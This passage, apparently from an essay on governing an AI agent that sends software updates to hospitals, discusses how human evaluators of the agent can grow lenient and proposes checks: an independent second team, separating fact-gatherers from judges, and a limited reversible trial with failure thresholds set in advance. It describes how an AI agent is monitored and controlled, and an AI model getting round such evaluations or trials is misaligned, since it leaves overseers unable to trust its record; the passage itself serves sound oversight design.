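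These measures, unlike isolation or very short terms, let engineers warn evaluators about faults and give evaluators time to learn the software. If the second team keeps finding that the evaluators are too lenient towards the agent's work, the company could also separate its fact-gatherers from its judges. That would require more people, so it makes sense to look for evidence of influence first.

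The company is least protected when the evaluators decide whether to give the agent wider authority, because neither blind scoring nor reference cases can test that decision. It could start with a limited trial. The evaluators might let the agent send updates to one hospital without a sign-off for three months, with staff ready to reverse them, and write down beforehand how many faulty updates would end the trial. The second team could then count the faulty updates itself, without relying on what the engineers had said about the agent.
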